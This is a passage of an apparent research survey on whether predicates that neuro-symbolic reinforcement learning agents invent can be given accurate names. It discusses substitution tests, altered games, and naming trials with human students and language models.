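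When a network computes a predicate, the rules that use it appear to shape its meaning at least as much as any definition does. In Seaquest, GRAIL's agent performed well with rules and reward but no proxies, probably because "go right if left_of" earns reward under only one orientation of left_of. Kangaroo has similar rules, but several ladders can satisfy the same rule, and good performance depended on the language model's definitions. How much outside help a predicate needs therefore depends on how many meanings the rules and the game leave open, and a designer may not discover the ambiguity until training goes wrong.

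None of these systems learned both the rules and the neural predicates from reward alone, with no teacher, definitions or constraints. The relabelling argument applies fully to that case, which would also best fit the term "predicate invention". Even for the easier cases, there is little published evidence on whether the learned predicates are recognisable. The results for EXPIL and dNL-ILP are mostly scores, and Shindo and colleagues judged GRAIL's heat maps by eye. Only Ye and colleagues report how often the learned predicates agreed with human labels, and they trained theirs without reward.

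## Testing a predicate's name in changed situations

To choose between two names for a predicate, a researcher has to find a state where the names imply different behavior and then check what the agent does. Such states can be rare in training, so researchers usually create them by changing the starting position, the size of the world or the rules of the game.

### Two descriptions of pred3

Jiang and Luo say that pred3, a predicate in their stacking policy, is true of the top block in any column at least two blocks high, and that it marks where a block should be moved. In the state ((a,b),(c),(d)), both descriptions fit b, and the agent puts c or d on it.

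In ((a,b),(d,c)), where b lies on a and c lies on d, pred3 is true of b and c. The printed policy gives no move here, because no block is loose. Someone relying on the second description would expect the agent to put a block on b or c, which would be a good move, since putting b on c and then a on b completes the column. The first description is still correct, but the second describes what a good player would do instead of what this policy does.

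The difference rarely shows up in training. With the printed weights, an agent that starts from four scattered blocks ends up with two columns of two in about 1.5% of runs, always through a mistake near the end. Someone who watched 100 runs would have a 22% chance of never seeing this state.

### New starting positions and larger worlds

Jiang and Luo tested their agents in changed versions of each task without retraining, but they did not compare names in this way. The table gives average returns over 500 runs. The neural baseline is a small conventional network, the best from five training runs. In the windy version of cliff-walking, the agent has a 10% chance of moving down whatever action it chooses.

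| Test | Rules | Neural baseline | Random | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, as in training | 0.910 | 0.940 | −0.292 | 0.940 |
| Stacking from two columns | 0.897 | −0.980 | −0.215 | 0.940 |
| Stacking seven blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | −0.973 | 0.880 |
| Cliff-walking, as in training | 0.862 | 0.877 | −1.096 | 0.880 |
| Cliff-walking from the top right | 0.809 | −0.980 | −0.966 | 0.920 |
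| Cliff-walking, 7 × 7 field | 0.824 | −1.122 | −1.107 | 0.840 |
| Windy, from the top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | −1.089 | 0.920 |
| Windy, 6 × 6 field | 0.345 | −1.110 | −0.907 | 0.748 |
| Windy, 7 × 7 field | 0.506 | −1.161 | −1.077 | 0.716 |

The two-column test starts in ((a,b),(d,c)). The optimal return is probably 0.960, because two moves are enough. An agent with only the printed clauses would act at random here, and just 4 of the 25 actions change anything. Its expected return is about 0.835, well below the measured 0.897. The same calculation came within 0.001 of the measured return in training. The trained agent therefore seems to have a weak preference for useful moves in this state, presumably from low-weight clauses that Jiang and Luo left out. Those clauses may favour putting b on c, which would fit the second description of pred3, but this can't be confirmed from the published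 weights.

With seven blocks, the standard deviation is 0.179, compared with 0.032 for five. About five complete failures in 500 runs would explain the larger value. Under the rules, such a failure could happen if the agent splits its column by mistake late in a run, because no loose block then remains and only 4 of the 64 actions change anything. Even if the agent then frees a block, pred3 may be true of the tops of two columns, and the agent is equally likely to put the block on either.

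The rules also explain the drop in cliff-walking return when the agent starts at the top right. The goal is four steps down the last column, where right() competes with down() and the agent often walks into the wall. If it moved down half the time, the four steps would take about eight actions and the return would be about 0.84. The measured return of 0.809 corresponds to between nine and ten actions. The printed weights fit this result better if the system combines the two clauses for down() with the probabilistic sum. That gives down() a value of 0.74 against 0.99 for right(), so the agent moves down 43% of the time and the return is 0.81. The flaw lowers the return only slightly in training because the usual route has only one step down.

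None of these tests distinguishes between possible names for the condition in the rule for up(), such as "in the bottom row" and "at the start". The new starting squares are all above the bottom row, and every square in that row except the original start still ends the run. Replacing the cliff with safe ground would distinguish between the names, because the printed rule sends the agent up from every square in the bottom row.

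### Why the neural baseline collapsed

The baseline scored −0.980 in every changed version of the stacking task, worse than random play. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later reported a similar result. The conventional network was near-optimal in training on stacking and unstacking but failed in most changed versions of STACK and ON.

In cliff-walking, part of the gap arises because the agents had different information. The network's only input is the agent's coordinates, so it cannot detect that the field has grown. The rules use last(X), and the designers supply the new last column as a fact. On the 7 × 7 field, the network's return of −1.122 is almost exactly what an agent gets by repeating the six moves of its old route and stepping into the cliff.

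The contrast is also less clear in the windy version, where the network beat the rules from all three new starting positions and failed only on larger fields. It may have handled the new positions well because the wind led it to visit more squares in training. On the larger fields, the rules did much better than the network but still fell well short of the optimum. Their return on the 6 × 6 field is consistent with falling into the cliff in about one run in four.

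### General rules with unnamed parts

Success in a larger world shows that a rule is general and rules out definitions that work only at the training size, such as a version of "above" that reaches just three levels. It does not show that the rule's invented predicates match concepts we can name. Some of this success is guaranteed whatever the predicates mean. The clauses mention no particular block, so if two blocks trade places, the policy makes the same moves with the labels exchanged.

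Neural logic machines, which compute their intermediate predicates with perceptrons, are the clearest counterexample. In *Neural Logic Machines* (2019), researchers trained them by reward on block worlds with at most 12 blocks. The machines then completed every test with 50 blocks, in 84 moves on average. On a sorting task, the researchers could recognise some of the learned behaviour as selection sort or bubble sort, but Zimmer and colleagues consider the modules that produce it uninterpretable. Jiang and Luo likewise write that it is unclear how to interpret the machines' policies.

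An agent can also cope with changes because of the form of its input. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compared Atari agents given each object's absolute position with agents given its position relative to the player. In altered games, a transformer network lost 30% of its performance with absolute positions and 4% with relative ones. For a simpler network, the losses were 62% and 7%. These agents have no named predicates, but GRAIL's valuation functions also take relative positions as input. Their continuing to work after the whole scene shifts is therefore only weak evidence that their names are right.

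### Games altered to expose shortcuts

More specific changes can reveal which objects an agent relies on. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduced SCoBots, agents that choose actions with a decision tree over relations between objects. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the SCoBot's decision tree made little use of the ball, which one would expect a good agent to follow, and instead used the vertical distance between the paddles. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between the vertical positions of the two is above 99%.

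The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of SCoBots and of conventional neural agents fell to the level of random play. This failure had not been evident from importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, because the maps marked the ball as well as both paddles. A SCoBot without access to the opponent's position learned to play both versions of the game.

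The relations in SCoBots had predefined meanings, so the mistake was about the policy as a whole ("it follows the ball"). Someone could make the same kind of mistake about an invented predicate. If the predicate were true whenever the opponent's paddle is higher than the agent's, someone who checked it in ordinary games would find that the name "the ball is above the agent" fits almost perfectly.

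Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered games. They argue that the best test is an easier game. Any player may do worse in a harder game, but a player who understands the task should not do worse when, for example, the cars in a road-crossing game stop moving. In a study with about 130 people and 15 altered games, their scores rose in 13. IMPALA, a neural agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

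Symbolic agents did better, but their performance also dropped. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of all the agents tested, 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that work with detected objects, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. An agent with readable concepts can therefore still use the wrong ones.

A drop in score also doesn't show which predicate is at fault, or whether any is. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys can earn more than rescuing the joey. If an altered version removes the monkeys, an agent that learned to punch them loses its main source of points, even if all its predicates have accurate names. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) warn that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They recommend separating changes in appearance,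 dynamics and reward.

JAXtari reimplements more than 45 Atari games and lets researchers edit the games' code directly. In its first results, for 15 games, conventional agents again performed worse under most modifications, including simplifications. JAXtari can also move the ladders in Kangaroo, which HackAtari cannot. Moving them would be a good test of GRAIL's left_of_ladder, which sometimes responds to a ladder on the wrong platform. Delfosse and colleagues tested only conventional agents, not rule-based ones.

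### A substitution test

Testing one predicate's name requires a more direct method. A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Write the name as a definition, using given predicates or a short program, and settle unclear cases in advance. For "top of the tallest column", this includes deciding what to do about ties.
2. Compare the extensions of the predicate and the definition, both in states the agent has visited and in constructed ones. A small block world allows a check of every arrangement, and a valuation function can be checked on a grid of positions. Since most predicates are false of most objects, a useful score is the number of objects that both pick out, divided by the number that at least one picks out.
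3. Put the definition into the policy in place of the predicate and leave everything else unchanged. If the predicate has soft truth values, substitute its own rounded version first, to separate the effect of rounding from the effect of the name.
4. Measure the change in actions and in return.

For the actions, let φ be the predicate and ν the written definition. The change in a state s is

```
Δ(s) = ½ Σₐ | π_φ(a|s) − π_ν(a|s) |
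```

This is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability, and 1 if they have no action in common. Rival names should go through the same steps. If two of them pass, the test states did not distinguish between them.

The printed stacking policy is small enough to work through by hand. The table uses the policy's crisp version, with every weight set to 1, and covers the 49 unfinished arrangements of four blocks.

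| Definition put in place of pred3 | States where extension changes | States where actions change | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a column of at least two | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| Top of the tallest column, if it has at least two blocks | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| Block on which an ideal player might put the next one | 1 | 1 | 0.933 |
| Top block of any column | 37 | 37 | about 0.81 |

The name "top block" clearly fails. In ((a,b),(c),(d)), the original policy puts c or d on b, each with probability 1/2. The substituted policy chooses among six moves, four of which are useless or start a second column, so Δ is 2/3.

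The name "top of the tallest column" passes every test with four blocks if ties count. With five, the extensions differ in ((a,b,c),(d,e)), where pred3 is true of c and e but only c tops the tallest column. The actions stay the same because there is no loose block to move. The behaviour first changes with six blocks. In ((a,b,c),(d,e),(f)), the original policy is equally likely to put f on c or e, while the substituted one always chooses c, so Δ is 1/2.

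The "ideal player" definition makes Jiang and Luo's second description precise. It differs from pred3 only when all the blocks are scattered. In that case it picks out every block, which gives the policy a first move that the learned rules lack. The wrong name therefore raises the return, so someone who checked only that the return had not fallen would accept it.

### Which steps researchers have carried out

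Shindo and colleagues have come closest to a full substitution test. The first stage of GRAIL's training changes only the predicates. Their comparison agent, which keeps the definitions a language model wrote, is therefore essentially the trained policy with written definitions in place of the learned predicates. In Kangaroo, this substitution cut the return by more than two thirds.

Expert definitions, which also require the player to be on the ladder's platform, scored slightly higher than the learned predicates. The general meaning of "left of the ladder" therefore does not describe the learned predicate well, while "left of the ladder, on the same platform" performs at least as well as the predicate itself. However, the comparison replaces all the predicates at once, so it cannot test a single name, and the expert result comes from an earlier paper. Shindo and colleagues report returns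 and goals, but not how often the actions changed.

The alignment loss covers part of the second step by comparing learned and written definitions on a grid of positions. Because it is a single average, it cannot distinguish sensible adaptation from error. A map of the disagreements, weighted by their effect on the agent's actions, would be more useful for judging a predicate's name.

Other researchers have built tools for the later steps but applied them to predicates that people or language models supplied. In *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes changes to a policy's predicates and rules after failed runs. The system reruns the policy and keeps a change only if the results improve and previously solved cases do not get worse. This shows whether a new definition is useful, but not whether it describes the old one, a difference the "ideal player" example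 demonstrates.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logic rules from the recorded behaviour of trained agents and measure, for each action, how well the rules match the agents' actual choices. They also use this measure to judge how well the policy for each action generalises. This is close to the fourth step, but users define the predicates beforehand, so their meanings are already known.

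None of these researchers took an invented predicate from a reward-trained policy through all four steps. Doing so for Jiang and Luo's block policies would take little computing, since the clauses are in print and a computer could check every arrangement of seven blocks. Testing the agent itself would also require the trained weights, including those of the clauses left out of the printed policies.

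## Trials of naming by people and language models

In early systems, a person proposed the names. *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) describes CIGOL, a program that received examples of a high-level predicate, generated related sub-concepts and prompted its human teacher to name them. It also queried the teacher to test its generalisations. A teacher who cannot name a sub-concept discovers this before many other rules depend on it.

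Later systems mostly print placeholders and leave the naming to whoever reads the program. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found only a few attempts to help with this naming. In one, from 2009, researchers built databases about cello playing so that performers could name the rules a program had proposed.

### McDermott's warning

A name can also make a symbol look more meaningful than it is. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for choosing such names. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it does some part of understanding. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics", and Melanie Mitchell later used the phrase to name a common fallacy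 about AI (*wishful mnemonics*, 2023). *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 leaves IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which is much less impressive.

An invented predicate starts out in the condition that McDermott recommended, since pred2 is as blank as G0034. The risk arises when someone adds a name, as Zimmer and colleagues did with IsGPC1. His test can also go further and remove the names of the given predicates. The stacking policy's definition of "stands on the floor" then becomes

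```
g7(X) ← g1(X,Y), g3(Y)
```

Replacing the names with blank labels doesn't change how the agent moves, because names play no part in the arithmetic. A reader can still work out when g7 is true from facts about g1 and g3, but has to look at actual block arrangements before thinking of the word "floor". So pred2 is readable partly because the reader knows the words "on" and "floor", and the designers' code supports that reading. GRAIL's left_of_ladder was named before training. If it had a blank label, an inspector would have to judge it by its heat map and the rule that uses it, which are the right evidence even when the predicate has a name.

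### Family relations with the names removed

In April 2016, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues applied much the same idea to human readers (*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*). Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report the same trial and a new one in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each student studied four programs about a family tree of 17 people. The programs defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", but the students saw only the name p.

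The researchers varied three things. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw q1 and q2 and meaningless names for the people. Two of each student's four programs used an invented predicate, p1, which meant "parent". Some students had to name the predicates before answering seven questions about each program, such as whether p(bill,bob) is true, and others had to name them afterwards.

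Familiar words raised the score for "grandfather" by about 1.6 questions out of seven (p = 0.03) and for "great-grandparent" by about 1.1, though the second effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The invented predicate, p1, helped with some programs and not with others, perhaps partly because of its effect on their length. Schmid and colleagues measure length by counting every occurrence of a predicate or variable. By that measure, p1 shortens "great-grandparent" from 96 symbols to 24 but lengthens "grandfather" from 18 to 21. It helped most clearly with "great-grandparent" when students had neither family words nor an early prompt to think of a name. It raised the score there by about 1.6 questions, but even this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

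The table shows how many students named p correctly and how many of the seven questions each group answered correctly on average.

| Target | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | Score, correct name | Score, wrong name | Score, no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 46 | 4 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 23 | 5 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 3.40 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 18 | 6 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 3.00 |
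| Ancestor | 32 | 39 | 7 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

Students who found the right name understood the program better on all four tasks. Muggleton and colleagues point out that answering the questions well may also help people recognise the predicate, so the name need not be the cause. Asking students to think of a name first did not generally improve their answers.

Misnaming a program often had little effect on students' scores. On three of the four programs, students who gave a wrong name still scored above five out of seven, compared with about three for guessing. They could work through the clauses by hand, because the program appeared again alongside the first question. On the fourth program, "ancestor", which is recursive, students who gave a wrong name did no better than guessing. Everyone also saw this program last, so tiredness may have contributed.

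Students who didn't know the name rarely left the answer blank. In 312 attempts, they gave 164 correct names, 126 wrong names and 22 non-answers. Every correct name was an everyday word, and the students had practised on "sibling". The published naming scores are for the target p. The students also had to name p1, but the papers do not report how many recognised it as "parent".

### Two instructive wrong answers

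Some students described "grandparent" as "parent of parent with 2 children", which Schmid and colleagues list as a description restricted to the given tree. The tree contains 16 pairs of grandparent and grandchild, linked by four people in the middle generation (alice, john, ted and harry), who each have exactly two recorded children. If the phrase means that the person in the middle has two children, it fits exactly the same pairs as "grandparent" in that tree, and only a different family could reveal the error. An observer makes the same mistake by naming an agent's predicate after a feature that all the training states happened to share.

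"Grandfather" had the fewest correct names, although it was among the shortest programs. Without the family words, its definition is

```
p(X,Y) ← q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) ← q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y)
```

If q1 means "father" and q2 means "mother", p is "grandfather". If q1 means "mother" and q2 means "father", p is "grandmother", and the rules give no basis for choosing between them. Most students in this condition still used family words, though a few gave abstract answers, such as "X and Y are connected via an internode" for "grandparent". That answer is less natural but goes no further than the symbols support. The ambiguity may explain some of the wrong names, although "grandfather" was also the first program the students saw.

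Schmid and colleagues chose relations they could expect participants to know already. They left predicates new to the reader for later work, and these matter most for policies learned from reward.

### Using a rule without a familiar name

The new trial in the 2018 paper tested whether learned rules can teach people something they could not find in the data themselves. Donald Michie had called a system that does this an "ultra-strong" learner. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the "grandparent" relation as made-up chemistry, so that the question became which reactions are exothermic. They gave the examples to Metagol, a supervised logic learner, which found four rules.

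Of the 43 students in the trial, 22 first had to find the rule from the same examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one was right. The other 21 students in this group averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The remaining 21 students in the trial saw the rules straight away and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

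People can therefore apply a learned definition even when its vocabulary means nothing to them and its label, "exothermic", is unrelated to its content. This supports the optimists' claim that clauses are readable, but it provides no evidence about invented predicates. The four-rule definition of "grandparent" is the one a learner needs when it does not invent "parent", and the only predicate people had to name was the disguised target.

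In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) moved from family relations to strategy, which is closer to a policy. Participants learned a two-player game with the same structure as noughts and crosses. Some received explanations in words and pictures, generated from rules that a logic learner had found. The researchers then measured how well people played in new positions. They define a window of conditions that a learned theory must satisfy to help. People taught with a theory outside the window did significantly worse than people who learned without any explanation.

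A correct symbolic theory can therefore make its readers worse at the task. Studying a policy's rules may likewise make a person play worse, even if the rules are faithful and the predicates have names. However, the explanations were already in ordinary language, so the participants did not have to recognise the concept that a placeholder stood for.

### Asking language models for the name

Gentili and colleagues tested seven language models on the naming task: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Command R+, Llama 3.2 3B, Falcon3 7B and FalconMamba 7B. These models are now old and three are small, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. How they succeeded and failed is more informative.

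The researchers took logic programs, replaced some predicate names with placeholders such as h0 or G, and asked each language model three times for "general and meaningful names". Each model then chose the best of its own suggestions. Most of the programs were handwritten, with rules about family relations, arithmetic and co-authorship. Across the 26 hidden names in these programs, GPT-4o and o3-mini each recovered 25, Gemini 21, Command R+ 19, Falcon3 and Llama 14 each, and FalconMamba one. In the arithmetic program, Llama swapped the names "even" and "odd", a kind of error that reward alone may not prevent inside a policy.

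The table lists the predicates that most models missed.

| Hidden name | Where it appeared | Models that found it |
|---|---|---|
| divisor | arithmetic program | 1 of 7 |
| least common multiple | arithmetic program | 2 of 7 |
| product | only in the body of another rule | 2 of 7 |
| quotient | only in the body of another rule | 2 of 7 |
| greatest common divisor | arithmetic program | 3 of 7 |
| absolute value | arithmetic program | 3 of 7 |
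| cousin | family program | 3 of 7 |

"Product" and "quotient" are not hard words. Six of the seven models found both when the arithmetic program included their definitions. The difficulty came from a separate test in which the models saw only how another rule used them:

```
least_common_multiple(X,Y,Z) ←
    G(X,Y,V), greatest_common_divisor(X,Y,W), H(V,W,Z)
```

Naming G and H requires recalling that the least common multiple of two numbers is their product divided by their greatest common divisor. When the rule was more familiar, six of seven models recovered "parent" just from its use in the rule for "grandparent". An inspector faces the same problem with a predicate that a neural network computes. The predicate has no clauses to read, so the first clue to its meaning is the rule that uses it, and how much that clue helps depends on how well the inspector knows the task.

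Giving the models more context did not reliably help. In a further test with the three weakest models, the researchers asked for one name at a time and added each to the program before asking for the next. FalconMamba rose from 0 to 11 correct names out of 16, mainly because it stopped copying the rules. Falcon3 fell from 12 to 10 and Llama from 9 to 8.

The study also used 24 predicates from a real chemistry dataset about substances that cause mutations. GPT-4o called the predicate for benzene "benzene_ring", but for anthracene, a molecule made of three joined rings, it described the rule's conditions, "fused_aromatic_tricycles_non_overlapping", instead of using the chemist's word. Gentili and colleagues consider the approach unsuccessful on this dataset and say that only an expert could judge many of the suggestions.

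### Who decides that a name is right?

Four of the seven models also acted as judges. They gave each suggestion 1 point if it was correct and precise, 0.5 if it was correct but too general, and 0 if it was wrong or imprecise. Fourteen people scored the suggestions for the handwritten programs in the same way. The models and the people usually preferred the same name. The table shows average scores.

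| Hidden name | Suggestion | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| product | compute product | 0.500 | 0.821 |
| product | find least common multiple intermediate | 0.625 | 0.321 |
| quotient | divide | 0.625 | 0.643 |
| quotient | compute lcm from gcd | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| divisor | is divisor | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| divisor | is divisible | 0.750 | 0.464 |

For "product" and "quotient", the model judges preferred names that described the predicate's role in the rule, like Jiang and Luo's "block to be moved", while the human judges preferred the names of the relations themselves.

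People also graded leniently. When the right answer was "parent", four of the 14 gave "ancestor" full marks and another four gave it half. People gave "complex calculation" 0.286 points as a name for "least common multiple", and models gave it 0.375, though it would fit almost any arithmetic. Under this scoring, a vague name can earn points without risking a penalty.

Matching words is an unreliable way of scoring as well. For the "divisor" predicate, o3-mini answered "divides" and got no credit in the count of correct names. Yet "X divides Y" normally means that X is a divisor of Y. The opposite problem affects the easiest case, which every model passed:

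```
P(A,B) ← author(A,C), author(B,C),
         researcher(A), researcher(B), paper(C)
```

Gentili and colleagues accept "coauthors" and several longer versions of it. But the rule doesn't require A and B to be different people, so it also holds when both are the same researcher, as long as that researcher has a paper. Comparing extensions would have caught this with just one single-author paper.

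### The one program that a learner wrote

Only one test used an invented predicate that a learning system had actually produced. Gentili and colleagues gave POPPER, a supervised logic learner, a map with ordinary roads and one-way streets, and had it learn which places are reachable from which. It invented a predicate for a single step:

```
inv1(X,Y) ← road(X,Y)
inv1(X,Y) ← one_way(X,Y)
```

GPT-5, used in place of the two earlier OpenAI models, suggested "direct_connection". Gemini suggested "directly_connected", and Command R+ and Llama suggested "is_connected". FalconMamba suggested "can reach", which describes the target predicate rather than the single step, and Falcon3 gave no answer. The researchers accepted the first four models' answers, and the model judges gave each of the three phrases a score of 0.833.

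"Has a direct route to" would fit inv1 better than "is connected". If a one-way street leads from a to b, inv1 is true of (a,b) and false of (b,a), but "is connected" suggests that the order makes no difference. People also use "is connected" for places several streets apart. No person scored this program, because the researchers added it after the human judges had finished. Its invented predicate was also an easy one, because the researchers had designed the task so that a one-step link would be the natural predicate to invent.

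### Predicates that arrive with names

A language model can also propose and name the predicate itself. In *ADVENT* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues do this for supervised logic learning. A model receives five positive and two negative examples of a concept, then names a candidate predicate and defines it in Prolog. The Prolog engine checks that the definition runs, applies the predicate to a sample of examples, and returns the results for positive and negative examples separately. The model can revise its proposal for up to three rounds. Aleph, an ordinary rule learner, then searches for a rule that uses the predicate.

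The nine target concepts were poker hands, from one pair to a royal flush. When learning one pair, a model first proposed a predicate for cards of the same suit. Prolog's results showed that this was also true of negative examples. The model then asked for the suit and rank of each card, saw that every positive example contained a repeated rank, and proposed

```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) ←
    exist_card(Hand,C1), exist_card(Hand,C2), C1 ≠ C2,
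    rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R)
```

Aleph alone learned none of the nine concepts when it could not rely on the cards' positions. With predicates from language models, the average success rate across seven models was 58%. It rose to 73% when the models criticised their own proposals and to 80% when Prolog checked the proposals instead. Self-criticism lowered the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 62% to 49%. Running definitions on examples appears to be a more reliable check than self-criticism.

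The meaning of a predicate's name does not affect how Prolog runs it, so the results would have been identical if the model had named the predicate above "has_red_card". Success in these experiments meant finding the correct rule, so the percentages do not measure the quality of the names. Yu and colleagues describe the rules as interpretable to humans but report no trial with readers. The models saw the poker hands disguised as trains, with cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers. The researchers translated the printed rules back into poker terms for readability.

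The language model took the train vocabulary used as a disguise at face value and did not recognise poker. When Yu and colleagues replaced "suit" and "rank" with labels such as X1 and X2, it recognised poker immediately. This is an unexpected addition to McDermott's warning about suggestive names, because in this case they hid the meaning more than blank ones did.

The printed names hold up fairly well against their definitions, though not perfectly. One predicate for straights is

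```
has_consecutive_ranks(Hand) ←
    min_rank(Hand,Min), max_rank(Hand,Max),
    Max = Min + 4, not has_duplicate_rank(Hand)
```

Five different ranks with a gap of four between the lowest and the highest must be consecutive, so the name is accurate for poker hands. In a three-card hand, 2, 4 and 6 would also satisfy the definition. The learned rule for one pair consists only of has_duplicate_rank, which is also true of a full house. Training could not reveal this problem because the negative examples for each concept came only from lower-ranked hands. Here the inaccurate name belongs to the target, which people named in advance, rather than to the invented predicate.

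Names may still affect which predicates this system reuses. Successful predicates go into a pool, and for each new task the model uses their names and definitions to choose which to reuse. Removing the pool lowered the average success rate from 80% to 67%. The pool raised the success rate by 31 percentage points for straight flushes, which combine two earlier concepts, but lowered it by 9 points for plain flushes. To find out how much the names contribute, researchers could keep the definitions in the pool and replace every name with a code such as G0034.

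### When there is no name to find

In most of these trials, a person or language model tries to recover an existing name that has been hidden. This measures how good they are at naming. A predicate learned from reward may not have any short name that fits it, but these trials don't test for that because they use only predicates that do.

Of the 13 invented predicates in the published policies, six are human relations without qualification. A namer that identified those six and made up a plausible phrase for each of the others would score 6 out of 6 on a hidden-name test, but 6 out of 13 if unwarranted names counted as errors. The prompts that Gentili and colleagues used require one suggestion for every predicate, so a model had no proper way to answer that a predicate has no good name.

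A false name could easily be accepted for the invented predicate in Jiang and Luo's ON policy. One of the policy's rules for move(X,Y) requires top(X) and the invented predicate pred(X,Y), which pairs any block lying on another block with the floor. A namer might well call pred(X,Y) "X can move to Y", and judges who looked only at that rule might accept the name because it sounds right there. But in a single column of four blocks, pred pairs three blocks with the floor, and the agent can lift only the top one. "No good name" would be a better answer, perhaps with the note "X lies on another block, and Y is the floor".

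People also misname predicates. Students in the family trial gave wrong names far more often than they left the question blank, and Sha and colleagues interpreted a range as the "safe jumping distance", although it records when a teacher jumped. A language model, however, can easily produce such names for thousands of predicates.

### A fair naming test

A fairer trial would mix predicates from policies that agents learned from reward with two kinds of control. One kind would be familiar relations with their names removed, to check that the namers are competent. The other would be random definitions from the same templates, to provide the baseline that the published readings lack. The people who built the system should not do the naming. Some namers should see the ordinary names of the given predicates and others should see only codes, as in the family trial.

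Every namer would need the option "no good name", and the scoring has to make it worth using. Suppose a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong name costs c points, and "no good name" scores 0 for a learned predicate. A namer who believes a name is right with probability p can expect

```
p − c · (1 − p)
```

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, a namer should always guess. With c = 1 it should answer only when more than 50% sure, and with c = 3 only when more than 75% sure. A namer could avoid all penalties by never answering, so the familiar relations need a separate score that counts refusals as misses.

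A second group would then test each name without seeing the definition. They would mark the objects the name applies to in states that neither the agent nor the namers had seen. The score is the overlap between their marks and the predicate's extension, measured as in the substitution test. For example, pred3 from the stacking policy is true of the top block of any column of at least two blocks. If b lies on a, while c and d stand alone, pred3 is true only of b. Readers of the name "top block" would mark b, c and d, for an overlap of 1/3. Readers of "top of a stack" would probably mark only b, though some might wonder whether a single block counts as a stack, and their disagreement would show that the name is vague. In a single column of four, both names would score 1, so how well the test separates names depends on the states chosen.

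This method would treat "divides" and "is a divisor of" as the same answer, and it would penalise "complex calculation" because nobody could say what it applies to. It needs a length limit, perhaps six words, or namers could copy out the definition. It also needs a fixed order for the arguments, because some students in the family trial answered "grandchildren" for "grandparent", which is the right relation with its arguments reversed.

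The names should also help people predict what the agent will do. To test this, three more groups could read the policy's rules: one with blank labels for the invented predicates, one with the proposed names, and one with the same names shuffled among the predicates. The definitions would stay hidden, since students in the family trial could often answer correctly by working through the clauses. The proposed names are useful only if readers predict better with them than with blank labels. If readers are as confident with the shuffled names as with the proposed ones, they are trusting the words regardless of what the predicates do.

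The 13 published predicates would be too few for a firm result. Even if they were a random sample, naming six of them would be consistent with a true share of nameable predicates anywhere from about 23% to 71%. A useful trial would need predicates from many training runs, including repeated runs on the same task and the failures that researchers rarely publish.
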